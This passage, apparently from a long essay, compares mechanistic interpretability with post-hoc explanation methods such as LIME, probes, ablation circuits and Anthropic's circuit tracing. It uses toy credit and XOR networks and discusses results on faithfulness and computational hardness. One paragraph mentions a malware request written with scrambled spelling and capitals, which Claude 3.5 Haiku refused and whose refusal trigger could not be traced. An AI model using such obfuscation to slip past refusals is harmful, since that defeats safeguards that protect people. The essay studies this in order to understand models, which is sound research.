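A surrogate can be both falsifiable and about the network alone, so these two conditions don't distinguish mechanistic interpretability from LIME. Only the requirements that the parts be real and the steps be complete can do that.

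In an appendix, Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that mechanistic interpretability is a third kind of interpretability, alongside interpretability by design and post-hoc interpretability. They describe post-hoc methods as taking a trained model and creating explanations that seem to correlate well with its behaviour. Such explanations may be "just-so stories" that happen to fit. Mechanistic interpretability, in their view, has something specific to discover, because a network that has learned to handle new cases contains an internal structure that produces its answers. They call the ideal account of that structure the ur-explanation, which researchers try to uncover.

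They get three varieties because they describe post-hoc methods as outputs-only. If "post-hoc" meant only that someone explains a model after training, their third variety would be a subdivision of the second. Their usage is reasonable and fits Rudin's remark about actual computations, but it makes their disagreement with people who call circuits post-hoc mostly about the word. The factual question is whether particular circuits describe the model's real steps.

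Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, also divide the field into inherent, post-hoc and mechanistic approaches, according to the kind of evidence each uses. They study attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between the words of a text. Early researchers mapped which words each head attended to and treated the maps as explanations. Others then found that very different attention patterns could produce the same predictions, and that removing the most attended words often made little difference. Kadem and Zheng class the maps as post-hoc because they only record a pattern, and ablation as mechanistic because the researcher removes a head and measures what changes.

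They add that the categories overlap and that one technique can serve different purposes. Causal evidence doesn't cleanly separate the categories either, because LIME also intervenes, by altering the application. Ablation differs in that the researcher intervenes inside the network.

### The case for calling it post-hoc

Other researchers, including Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, divide interpretability into intrinsic and post-hoc, and count reverse engineering as post-hoc. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys language models with built-in transparency and contrasts them with post-hoc analysis, which applies external tools to a trained, fixed model. It lists sparse autoencoders and causal interventions on internal components among these tools, along with LIME and SHAP.

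Gao and colleagues say that post-hoc methods are fundamentally limited because they depend on approximations instead of the model's own computation. This is true of sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct activations with some error. It is not obviously true of switching off an attention head and observing the output, and Gao and colleagues concede that such interventions are more faithful, at least locally. They still object that the findings are too fine-grained to assemble easily into an account of the whole model. This is a good objection, but it concerns incompleteness rather than reliance on approximations.

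Gao and colleagues' definitions of post-hoc and intrinsic interpretability also overlap. Their survey defines post-hoc methods by when people apply them and intrinsic ones by where the readable parts are. A method counts as intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. The neurons in a correctly identified circuit lie on that path, so a circuit found in an ordinary network after training meets both definitions. Gao and colleagues presumably want to reserve "intrinsic" for readability that a designer put there, but then the distinction depends on timing again.

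Madsen and colleagues define post-hoc explanation as explaining a model after it has been developed without regard for explanation. They put gradient methods and probes in this category. They mention mechanistic interpretability separately, as an emerging way to understand models, and don't say which category circuits belong to. But they count pictures of what activates a neuron as post-hoc. Researchers rely on such pictures when they argue that a neuron detects curves or dogs' heads, and Madsen and colleagues cite experiments, theory and user studies that challenge the pictures' usefulness for identifying what a particular neuron does.

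Their best argument for the timing definition is the track record of methods that meet it. Researchers have repeatedly proposed post-hoc explanations, published many papers on them, and then found them unfaithful. Since nothing about the model guarantees a faithful explanation, nobody can tell in advance whether a new method will produce one. Mechanistic interpretability studies models that also lack this guarantee, so this history is a reason to be suspicious of it. We should be less suspicious where researchers test a model's internal steps, because most of the failed methods never made predictions about them.

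Some researchers would rather drop the question of categories. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare an explanation to an average, which reduces a large dataset to one number. In their terms, an explanation is a statistic of a function,

F(f, D, x),

which takes a model f, a distribution of data D and a particular input x, and returns a short list of numbers. They count saliency maps, LIME, probes and sparse autoencoders. The difference they see is that a post-hoc method applies one fixed statistic to every model, while mechanistic interpretability usually looks for a statistic that suits one particular model. In both cases they want researchers to say which specific question the result answers.

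That is sound advice, but the formula includes only the function f, and the dispute is about how a network computes it. A network that computes b + max(0, a − b) and one that computes a + max(0, b − a) have the same f, so no statistic of f can distinguish them. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some methods require replacing the function with the network's parameters. With that change, the formula gives a precise test of whether a method is outputs-only, which is whether it always returns the same explanation for two networks with identical outputs. A method that does so cannot show how either network works.

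In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) treats mechanistic interpretability as part of explainable AI, the field that Rudin criticises, but holds that it gives a distinctive form of explanation, which philosophers of science know from biology. A biologist explains what a heart does by breaking it into parts, finding what each part does, and showing how the parts work together. On this view, a saliency map can help someone find the parts of a network, but it isn't a mechanistic explanation by itself.

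### Five explanations compared

A gradient saliency map is made after training, but it comes from the network itself. It is also outputs-only, because it depends only on how the output changes with the input, even though software needs the weights to calculate it. In the two-month example, a small increase in this month's credit use raises the result by the same amount, and a small change in last month's does nothing. The gradients are therefore 1 and 0 for both the network and the researcher's mistaken formula. The map shows exactly how the output responds to small changes near this application, but not the steps that produce the output.

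A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a layer's activations. One might probe a middle layer of the bank's network for the applicant's postcode. If the probe succeeds, that layer contains information about postcodes, but the network may never use it. Madsen and colleagues report that probes for grammatical properties have done as well on untrained networks as on trained ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from Jacqueline Harding three conditions for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and an intervention on the activations must be able to make the model treat an input as having the property when it doesn't. A probe tests only the first condition. It is a second model, but it doesn't imitate the network, and it describes neither the network's outputs nor the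 steps that produce them.

A circuit found by ablation consists of the network's own parts, so it isn't a second-hand explanation. But researchers choose those parts by disabling components one at a time, setting each activation to zero or to its average, and keeping the ones whose removal noticeably changes the output. They then usually check whether the circuit gives the same outputs as the whole network, which tests behavioural faithfulness. A circuit can pass this test even if the account of what each component does is wrong. It can also be incomplete. Kadem and Zheng explain that if two heads do the same job, removing either one alone has little effect, so a researcher who tests them separately may discard both.

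A replacement model built from sparse autoencoders is necessarily a second-hand account of the original model, because it substitutes more readable components for some of the original's parts. It can still match more than the original's outputs, and researchers can measure how far it departs from the original by comparing activations at each layer as well as the final outputs.

Mechanistic interpretability has its strongest case when researchers read an algorithm from a network's weights and then check it. As an example, Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the account by Neel Nanda and colleagues of a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. They regard this account as faithful layer by layer. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that replicates a black box, and one could object that an algorithm precise enough to run is such a model. But she also notes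 in parentheses that a model with a completely faithful explanation would be interpretable. A complete and readable algorithm would therefore show that the network was not a black box, even though nobody designed it to be readable.

| Explanation | Late? | Second-hand? | Outputs-only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency map | Yes | No | Yes |
| Linear probe | Yes | Yes, but it doesn't imitate the network | No, but it doesn't give the steps either |
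| Circuit found by ablation | Yes | No | Possibly, until someone tests the steps |
| Sparse-autoencoder replacement model | Yes | Yes | Not entirely; depends on the error at each layer |
| Algorithm read from the weights and checked | Yes | Only if someone runs it as a separate program | No, for the inputs and layers checked |

All five come after training, so a definition based on timing puts a postcode probe and a verified algorithm in the same category. That grouping is fine for organizing a survey, but it is a poor guide for a judge or a bank deciding which explanations to believe.

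### Aiming at a mechanism and finding one

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument is weakest where it moves from defining the field to making a claim about its explanations. They count an explanation as a valid mechanistic one if it *is* ontic and causal-mechanistic. On a strict reading, a circuit diagram that names parts the network doesn't have is not a mechanistic explanation. The third kind would then contain no fictitious mechanisms, but nobody could tell whether a new circuit belonged to it without first testing the circuit. On a looser reading, the definition describes what researchers are trying to produce, so the third kind would include their mistakes, and belonging to it would be no reason to trust an explanation. Either way, the bank could not reassure its applicant by telling her that its explanation was mechanistic.

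Some mechanistic explanations have been wrong. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research groups that studied the same task and produced apparently valid mechanistic explanations of the same model, although the proposed mechanisms contradict each other. They also cite explanations that looked plausible but corresponded to nothing inside the network. They attribute this same failing to post-hoc methods when they distinguish those methods from mechanistic interpretability.

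Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a well-tested explanation is probably true. They adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that it would be a miracle if theories predicted so many new observations while being badly wrong. Similarly, they argue, if an explanation successfully predicts the activations at each layer, and interventions confirm its account of what those activations represent, it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had the mechanism wrong.

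This argument is persuasive for an explanation that has passed such tests. It gives little support to one that researchers have checked only against outputs, because many different mechanisms produce the same outputs, so it would be no coincidence if a wrong explanation matched them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the stronger evidence is often missing. They note that some mechanistic explanations do worse layer by layer and noticeably change the model's performance when researchers substitute them for part of its computation. They add that current statistical tests may be much too weak to establish explanatory faithfulness.

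Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the same argument to show that there is something to find. A network that predicts new cases well must have captured some real structure, so it would be odd if its internals were meaningless. But this leaves open whether people could understand that structure. They recognise that some networks may have memorised answers or rely on a collection of faulty shortcuts. They also consider "alien concepts", which a network might need for its computation but no explanation could convey to a human.

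They therefore introduce a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, whose weaker version is that people can understand most of what matters to a network's behaviour. They say that the field depends on this conjecture, but they offer no argument that it is true. Reverse engineering is at a disadvantage here because it starts after training. Someone who limits a credit model to three conditions with whole-number points knows before training that an applicant will be able to follow the result, while someone who reverse engineers a finished network has to try it to find out whether people can understand it.

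## What full access to the weights changes

Researchers who reverse engineer the bank's network can read every weight and activation exactly, change any of them, and run the same application again, though they cannot promise that anyone will understand what they find. If they say that a particular neuron caused the refusal, anyone with the same access can switch it off and see whether the decision changes. A defender of mechanistic interpretability can therefore reply to Rudin that others can detect a false claim about a mechanism, whereas a surrogate's mistakes often go undetected.

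Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that interpretability researchers can observe a network exactly, reproduce experiments perfectly, and intervene at any point in the network, while other scientists work with imprecise instruments and experiments that never repeat exactly. The two authors compare this position to that of a physicist who could see and move every atom.

Yet they also say understanding neural networks "remains elusive", and use David Marr's three levels of analysis to explain what is missing. The computational level is the task, which for the bank's network is estimating the risk of default. The algorithmic level is the procedure, including what the intermediate quantities represent. The implementation level is the arithmetic that carries out the procedure. Full access gives researchers essentially everything at the implementation level, but they still have to work out the algorithm.

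### Opening the box

White-box access removes secrecy but not complexity. People could probably read COMPAS if it were published, but a published neural network would still be a black box. Companies that train large networks have every weight and still face this problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that people specify how these models learn but not what they learn.

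Software calculates gradient saliency maps from the weights too, so access to the weights doesn't distinguish a circuit from a saliency map either. The relevant difference is whether researchers use that access to test a claim about the steps in the network's computation.

An auditor without access could submit pairs of applications that differ only in postcode and compare the results. With access, the auditor could also look for neurons that respond to postcodes and disable them to see what happens. That might expose a dependence on postcode that appears only for a rare combination of inputs nobody thought to submit. But the applicant usually has no access, so she has to rely on the bank or the auditor to do this honestly.

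### Telling two mechanisms apart

Suppose the bank sends an application to manual review when exactly one of two records confirms the applicant's income. Let *a* be 1 if her employer's record confirms it and 0 otherwise, and let *b* be the same for her tax record. Computer scientists call this function exclusive or, or XOR. There are at least two ways to compute it:

- Formula A: (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
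- Formula B: (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

Formula A checks that at least one of the two records confirms the income and that they don't both confirm it. Formula B checks whether only the first record confirms it or only the second does.

| a | b | a OR b | a AND b | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
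| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

The formulas agree on all four possible inputs, so nobody could tell them apart from the outputs.

Two hidden neurons are enough to implement either formula. For formula A, one neuron is r = max(0, 1 − a − b), which is 1 only when neither record confirms the income. The other is q = max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 only when both do. The output is 1 − r − q. For formula B, the neurons are max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a), and the output is their sum.

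When both records confirm an application, both neurons in the formula B network are already at 0, so switching off either one changes nothing. In the formula A network, switching off q changes the output from 0 to 1 and sends the application to review. Someone who thought this network used formula B would have predicted no change, so a single run is enough to show that they were wrong.

Reading the activations would have suggested the answer, because q is active only when both records confirm the income. But, like a successful probe, the activations wouldn't show that the network uses q. If the weight from q to the output were zero, q would activate in the same way, but switching it off wouldn't change the output. Researchers need to switch q off to rule this out.

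This is a real advantage over LIME and the best reason to treat a tested circuit differently from a surrogate. The example is easy, though, because it has two candidate formulas and each intermediate value has its own neuron. Interventions can refute a wrong candidate like formula B, but in a large network researchers still have to think of the right algorithm and find where the network stores its intermediate values. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that the approach that scales to language models generally cannot discover an algorithm that nobody specified in advance.

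### One network, two algorithms

Sometimes both formulas pass. A third network for the same task has three hidden neurons. Two copy *a* and *b*, and the third, *q*, is 1 when both records confirm the income. The network computes *a* + *b* − 2*q* and sends the application to review if the result is above one half.

A researcher looking for formula A can find "either record confirms" as the weighted sum a + b − q, and "both confirm" as q. A researcher looking for formula B can find "only the employer confirms" as a − q, and "only the tax office confirms" as b − q. Each can then copy one of their two quantities from the network's run on one application into its run on another, adjusting the neurons to keep the other quantity the same. For every combination of applications, the network's decision changes exactly as that researcher's formula predicts, so more tests of this kind won't settle which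 formula the network uses.

Researchers have found the same problem in experiments. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, cite work by Maxime Méloux and colleagues showing that many algorithms can match the same neural network. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* says that perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery is that researchers can find several distinct circuits for one behaviour of a language model, depending on how they do the analysis.

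One reply is that researchers shouldn't expect a unique explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a simpler causal model that reproduces a circuit's output to within a chosen error. Under this definition, every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. Other interpretations group its parts more or less coarsely, so there cannot be just one. Similarly, street-by-street directions and "take the motorway north" can both accurately describe the same route. Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless argue that a network's ur-explanation is unique.

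For the review network, the lack of a unique explanation seems harmless. The applicant can learn from either formula A or formula B that the bank sent her application to review because her records disagreed. But the choice between explanations can matter a great deal to someone who wants to change the network.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows why with a toy network that has six components and two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Suppose x₁ is 1 if an applicant lives in the north of the city, and x₂ is 1 if she has missed a payment.

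| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ each |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ each |
| v₆ | x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0 |

The network combines all six with XOR, so its output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output always equals x₂ and depends only on the missed payment.

There are 64 ways to keep some of these components and set the rest to zero, and 16 of them reproduce the network's output for every input. In five of the 16, removing any part changes the output. These five are v₁ alone and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. The network seems to ignore where applicants live if a researcher reports v₁, but it seems to use the applicant's district and then cancel it out if the researcher reports v₂ and v₄.

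The applicant can accept any of the five because her district makes no difference to the result, but an engineer can't. If he takes v₁ to be the whole mechanism and deletes v₄ as unused, the remaining components no longer cancel, and the network's output becomes x₁, so it decides entirely by district. He could have discovered this beforehand by disabling v₄ in the full network, which is a good use of white-box access. Testing v₁ in isolation would not have revealed it.

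### Maps that fit almost anything

In the three-neuron network, researchers used weighted sums to match neurons with the quantities in each formula. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if any function can be used. They studied causal abstraction, a framework in which an algorithm counts as a description of a network if changing a quantity in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. The function that matches activations to quantities is called the alignment map.

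They prove that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Every layer has some set of activations that would produce any desired output.
- The network has enough parts to arrange the algorithm's steps in order.
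- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If a layer's activations still identify the input, a flexible enough map can look up the algorithm's value at that step. If some activations produce each possible output, the map can also use the ones that produce whatever the algorithm predicts after an intervention. The network then passes the test because the map was built to give the right answers.

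The two-neuron network for formula B violates the second assumption. Both its neurons are 0 whether both records confirm the income or neither does, so no map could recover "both confirm" from them, and formula A cannot fit. Large networks are less likely to rule out an algorithm this way. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, transformers, the networks behind current language models, almost surely keep all the information about their input when they start training.

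A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so they also tried to train such maps. They measured success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tests in which copying a quantity between two runs gives the output the algorithm predicts. In one task, a small network receives two pairs of lists of numbers and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. When the maps could use only weighted sums, accuracy for algorithms that first compare the lists within one or both pairs fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that earlier layers hold the comparisons. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the comparisons were held. The most complex maps scored above 80% even on networks with random weights.

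In the more striking language model experiment, a text introduces Juana and Kristi, then says that Kristi gave something to someone, and the model should predict "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and picks the name accordingly. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. They could also match it to the two smallest models, which never learned the task.

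An untrained model has no method for picking the right name, so if it passes the test for the ABAB–ABBA algorithm, the map must have supplied the algorithm. Researchers who used the same kind of map on a trained model could get an equally good score and learn nothing about that model. This is close to Rudin's worry about surrogates, except that the second model, the map, is part of the test meant to check the explanation.

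Not every attempt succeeded. For an algorithm that copies the first list and works out the answer from there, accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small. Accuracy was also low when the test used names that hadn't appeared in the map's training data, although the maps did generalise to new examples of the kind they were trained on. Researchers can therefore catch some spurious maps by testing them on new kinds of input.

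The most common reply is to allow only linear maps, which use weighted sums. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect fit only after full training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress on the task, which began around training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout training. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the linear result is more informative, but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

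The restriction is safe only if networks store the relevant quantities linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a quantity from an algorithm non-linearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store such quantities non-linearly. That is mildly reassuring about large models, but researchers who search mostly with linear maps would probably miss any counterexamples. Linear maps can also still fit two different algorithms, as the three-neuron network shows.

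Another remedy is to measure how well a map does on a control task that it could pass only by memorising. The idea comes from older debates about probes, where complex probes could also memorise answers that the network didn't contain, and Aryaman Arora and colleagues have applied it to causal abstraction. Running the same test on an untrained copy of the network would be a sensible minimum. If the algorithm fits both networks equally well, the test is no evidence about what training produced.

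### The cost of finding a circuit

Even when researchers know exactly what they want from a circuit, finding one may take too long. If the bank's network has 300 neurons, it has 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) possible subsets of neurons. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* argues that, contrary to common belief, being able to observe and perturb everything in a network doesn't offer a shortcut to understanding it. Some basic questions about circuits are infeasible to answer even approximately.

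*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) works this out in detail for networks like the bank's, built from ordinary layers of neurons. One problem it analyzes is finding a circuit of at most a given size that produces the network's output on its own for one input. This problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed circuit, but no known method is guaranteed to find one without the time growing explosively in the worst case. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and under all five kinds of approximation the paper considers.

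Finding a circuit that works for all inputs is harder still, and belongs to a class of problems for which even the standard solvers for NP-complete problems are not enough. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test dataset often fail elsewhere. The refused applicant might need only a circuit that accounts for her own application, but a regulator who wants to know how the bank treats everyone needs one that works for all inputs.

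Similarly, it is NP-hard to find a small set of neurons whose removal changes a decision, or a small set that can be patched to change it. Explanations from outside the network can also be hard to compute. Finding the smallest set of inputs that settles a decision, whatever values the other inputs take, is hard even for a network with one hidden layer.

These results describe the worst case, which researchers may not meet in practice. Finding the rule lists that Rudin recommends also means searching a huge number of candidates, yet CORELS finished in under a minute on the Florida data. Trained networks might likewise have some structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but say the evidence so far is against it, because current search methods often give inconsistent results and unfaithful circuits.

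They recommend looking for a quasi-minimal circuit instead of a minimal one. Removing any neuron from a minimal circuit breaks it. A quasi-minimal circuit has only one neuron known to be essential and may contain many that do nothing. To find such a circuit, a researcher could put the 300 neurons in some order and remove them from the front. The full network gives the right output and an empty one does not, so at some point removing one more neuron must break it. The researcher can find that neuron in about nine tests by repeatedly halving the range it could be in.

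Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular automated methods, which remove components one at a time when doing so barely changes the output, succeed mainly at this easier task. That would explain why the circuits these methods find often contain unnecessary parts. A quasi-minimal circuit can still be useful because it identifies a neuron whose removal breaks the circuit, but it would be a mistake to tell an applicant that everything in the circuit contributed to the decision to refuse her.

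Some precise questions also take little computation to answer if they concern few neurons. Suppose an auditor has found ten neurons that respond to postcodes and wants to know whether disabling any combination of them would change a particular refusal. A computer can try all 1,023 combinations. This question is narrower than how the network works, but a discrimination case may depend on it.

Newer methods also trade completeness for speed. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents CircuitLasso, which learns the connections between a language model's components without the usual interventions. The computation it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of components under study. This is consistent with the hardness results, because a fast method need not find the smallest circuit or even a correct one. Skipping interventions also gives up the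 main benefit of white-box access, so researchers would have to test the connections afterwards.

### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues take a different approach and try to prove that a circuit is faithful. Researchers usually compare a circuit with the full network on a sample of inputs, and the two might disagree just beside a tested point. Suppose a circuit gives the right risk for an applicant who uses 60% of her credit limit. Hadad and colleagues would ask whether it stays within, say, one percentage point of the network's estimate for every value between 55% and 65%. In symbols, they require

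‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in the region,

where f_G is the full network, f_C is the circuit with everything outside it fixed at constant values, and δ is the largest acceptable difference.

To check this, they join the network and a copy of the circuit so that both receive the same input. A verification program then tries to prove that no input in the region makes the outputs differ by more than δ. A similar test covers the values that researchers substitute for the neurons outside the circuit. Setting those neurons to zero or to an average is somewhat arbitrary, so the program checks every set of values they could take for inputs in the region.

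They tested the method on image networks standard in verification research. The circuits it found were proven faithful across whole regions, whereas even infinitesimal changes broke the faithfulness of circuits chosen by sampling. This answers one serious complaint about circuits, that they may hold only for the examples someone tested. However, the proofs can take a lot of computation, and searching for a smaller circuit requires many of them. Finding a circuit from which no single part can be removed can take a number of checks that grows with the square of the network's size, so the bank's 300-neuron network might require tens of thousands.

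The guarantees also concern outputs. In the six-component network, all five of the smallest-looking circuits match the output for every input, even when the other components take their values from any other application. Both v₁ alone and v₂ with v₄ could therefore be proved faithful. Requiring the fewest components would select v₁, but that circuit would have led the engineer to delete v₄, and finding the smallest circuit is intractable in general.

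## How faithful recovered mechanisms are

According to Rudin's fidelity dilemma, an explanation either disagrees with the model somewhere, so people cannot fully trust it, or agrees so completely that they could use it instead of the model. Researchers' accounts of mechanisms in large language models have measurable gaps, as in the first case, while their accounts of a few small networks trained on arithmetic are nearly exact, as in the second.

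### Building a replacement model

The best-known method for large models is circuit tracing, developed by the AI company Anthropic. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied it to a small 18-layer language model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024.

Both models are transformers. They have attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process each token separately. The MLP layers are ordinary layers of neurons, much like those in the bank's network. Every layer reads from the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token, and adds its output to that list. Many MLP neurons are polysemantic, so a circuit that connected them directly would be hard to read.

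Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Instead of rebuilding a layer's own activations, a transcoder takes the input to an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output, using a small number of active features. In their cross-layer version, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and of every later one. If xᵢ is the residual stream at layer i and yᵢ is the MLP's real output there, the transcoder computes

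aᵢ = JumpReLU(Eᵢxᵢ)

ŷᵢ = D₁ᵢa₁ + D₂ᵢa₂ + … + Dᵢᵢaᵢ

Eᵢ is a table of weights that turns the residual stream into feature activations aᵢ, and the function JumpReLU sets any activation below a threshold to zero. The table Dⱼᵢ determines what the features of layer j add to ŷᵢ, the predicted output of layer i. Training reduces the sum of two terms, the squared distance between ŷᵢ and the actual output yᵢ across all layers and a penalty for active features. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku.

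The researchers then build a replacement model, which is the original with every MLP output swapped for the transcoder's prediction. People have trained this second model to imitate the first, so it fits Rudin's definition of an explanation, although it imitates each layer and not only the final output. The best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts.

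Rudin thought 90% agreement was too low. The comparison is somewhat unfair to circuit tracing, because a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, whereas the bank only approves or refuses. The researchers also tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, to leave out obvious continuations. Still, a model that disagrees with the original half the time is not an acceptable stand-in for it.

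To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues instead build a *local* replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction, and add that difference back as an error term at every layer and token. They also keep the original's values for the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and for the factors that rescale its activations. On that prompt, the local replacement model then has exactly the same output as the original.

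This exact match is no evidence that the explanation is right. Suppose the network puts the refused applicant's risk of default at 31% and a surrogate puts it at 25%. Adding an error term of six percentage points makes the two agree. A useless surrogate that puts everyone's risk at zero would agree just as well with an error term of 31 points. Judging the explanation therefore requires knowing how much of the result comes from the error terms.

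The last step is to draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens. An arrow from feature s to feature t has the weight

A = a × w,

where a is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection from s to t. Because the researchers have fixed the attention patterns and the rescaling, the arrows into a feature simply add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Software therefore removes the least influential nodes, typically cutting their number by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers label the remaining features by hand and group the ones that do similar jobs.

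### Testing a graph on the original model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used circuit tracing to study how Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The resulting graph contained two routes to "Austin". In the first, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The second went directly from Dallas to Austin, as it would if the model had memorised the link.

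The researchers then intervened on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. They also traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original sentence and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

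This experiment answers part of Rudin's objection to second models. The researchers took a hypothesis from the replacement model but tested it on the original. If the original had relied entirely on the shortcut, it should not have answered "Sacramento".

The tests are less demanding than they may appear. Ameisen and colleagues usually change whole groups of features at once, try several ranges of layers, and use the one with the largest effect. Some of the agreement is also automatic, because the procedure holds earlier layers at chosen values, so certain effects have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues recognise this and give most weight to effects on the model's output, such as the change from Austin to Sacramento.

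Ameisen and colleagues also report broader measurements.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How far are the predicted MLP outputs from the real ones? | About 11.5% error for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku |
| How much of the influence on the output runs through features alone, without error terms? | 61% in one example graph |
| Does a feature's influence on another in the graph predict what happens when someone disables it? | Rank correlation of 0.72 |
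| Does changing a feature have the same effect in the local replacement model as in the original? | Cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and worse further on |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement in order, and a cosine similarity of 1 would mean perfect agreement in direction. The last row matters most for mechanistic faithfulness. The two models respond similarly one layer after a change, but the discrepancies compound from layer to layer. A graph can therefore be a fair guide to the next step in a computation but become unreliable for much later steps.

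Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The examples they published are the successes, which is a reasonable way to show that a mechanism exists. But a bank that has to give reasons for every refusal could not limit its explanations to the quarter of cases it understands.

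### Where the graphs fail

Error terms have no incoming arrows, so a path traced back to one stops there. Usually this leaves a gap in the account, but sometimes the gap covers most of it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and they couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They suspect that the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text.

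Circuits built from sparse autoencoders have the same problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which the circuits that researchers interpreted had a faithfulness score of 0.21. On the usual scale, a circuit scores 1 if it performs as well as the whole model. Removing the error terms for the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the part of the circuit that researchers could interpret depended on a remainder they could not.

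Circuit tracing also leaves out how the model decides where to attend, because the researchers fix the attention patterns in advance. If a story mentions Aunt Sally and a later sentence breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier, not that the model found it by searching for a previous "Aunt". When Haiku chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to a feature marking that option as correct, but did not show how the model identified it as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation makes many of their graphs "essentially useless".

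A replacement can even match every layer's output and still have the wrong steps. Suppose one layer of the bank's network detects a missed payment, and the next layer uses that result to detect a risky borrower. A single cross-layer feature for missed payments could write to both layers' outputs, with no feature for risky borrowers. Both outputs would be right, and using one feature instead of two would lower the penalty for active features. But the graph would show one step where the network takes two. Ameisen and colleagues observed something similar when a model had to complete the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to Denmark". A graph from ordinary transcoders, each trained on one layer, showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark activating each other in turn, while the cross-layer graph omitted this exchange. If the exchange happens in the original model too, the cross-layer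 graph is unfaithful.

### Replacement models in 2026

Later transcoders leave less to the error terms, but a large gap remains. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) presents a transcoder that can use more features in some layers than in others. Its graphs scored highest of four designs over 100 prompts. On average, 61.7% of the influence on the output ran through features alone. On a more lenient measure, which gives partial credit when most of a node's inputs are features, the graphs scored 90.2%.

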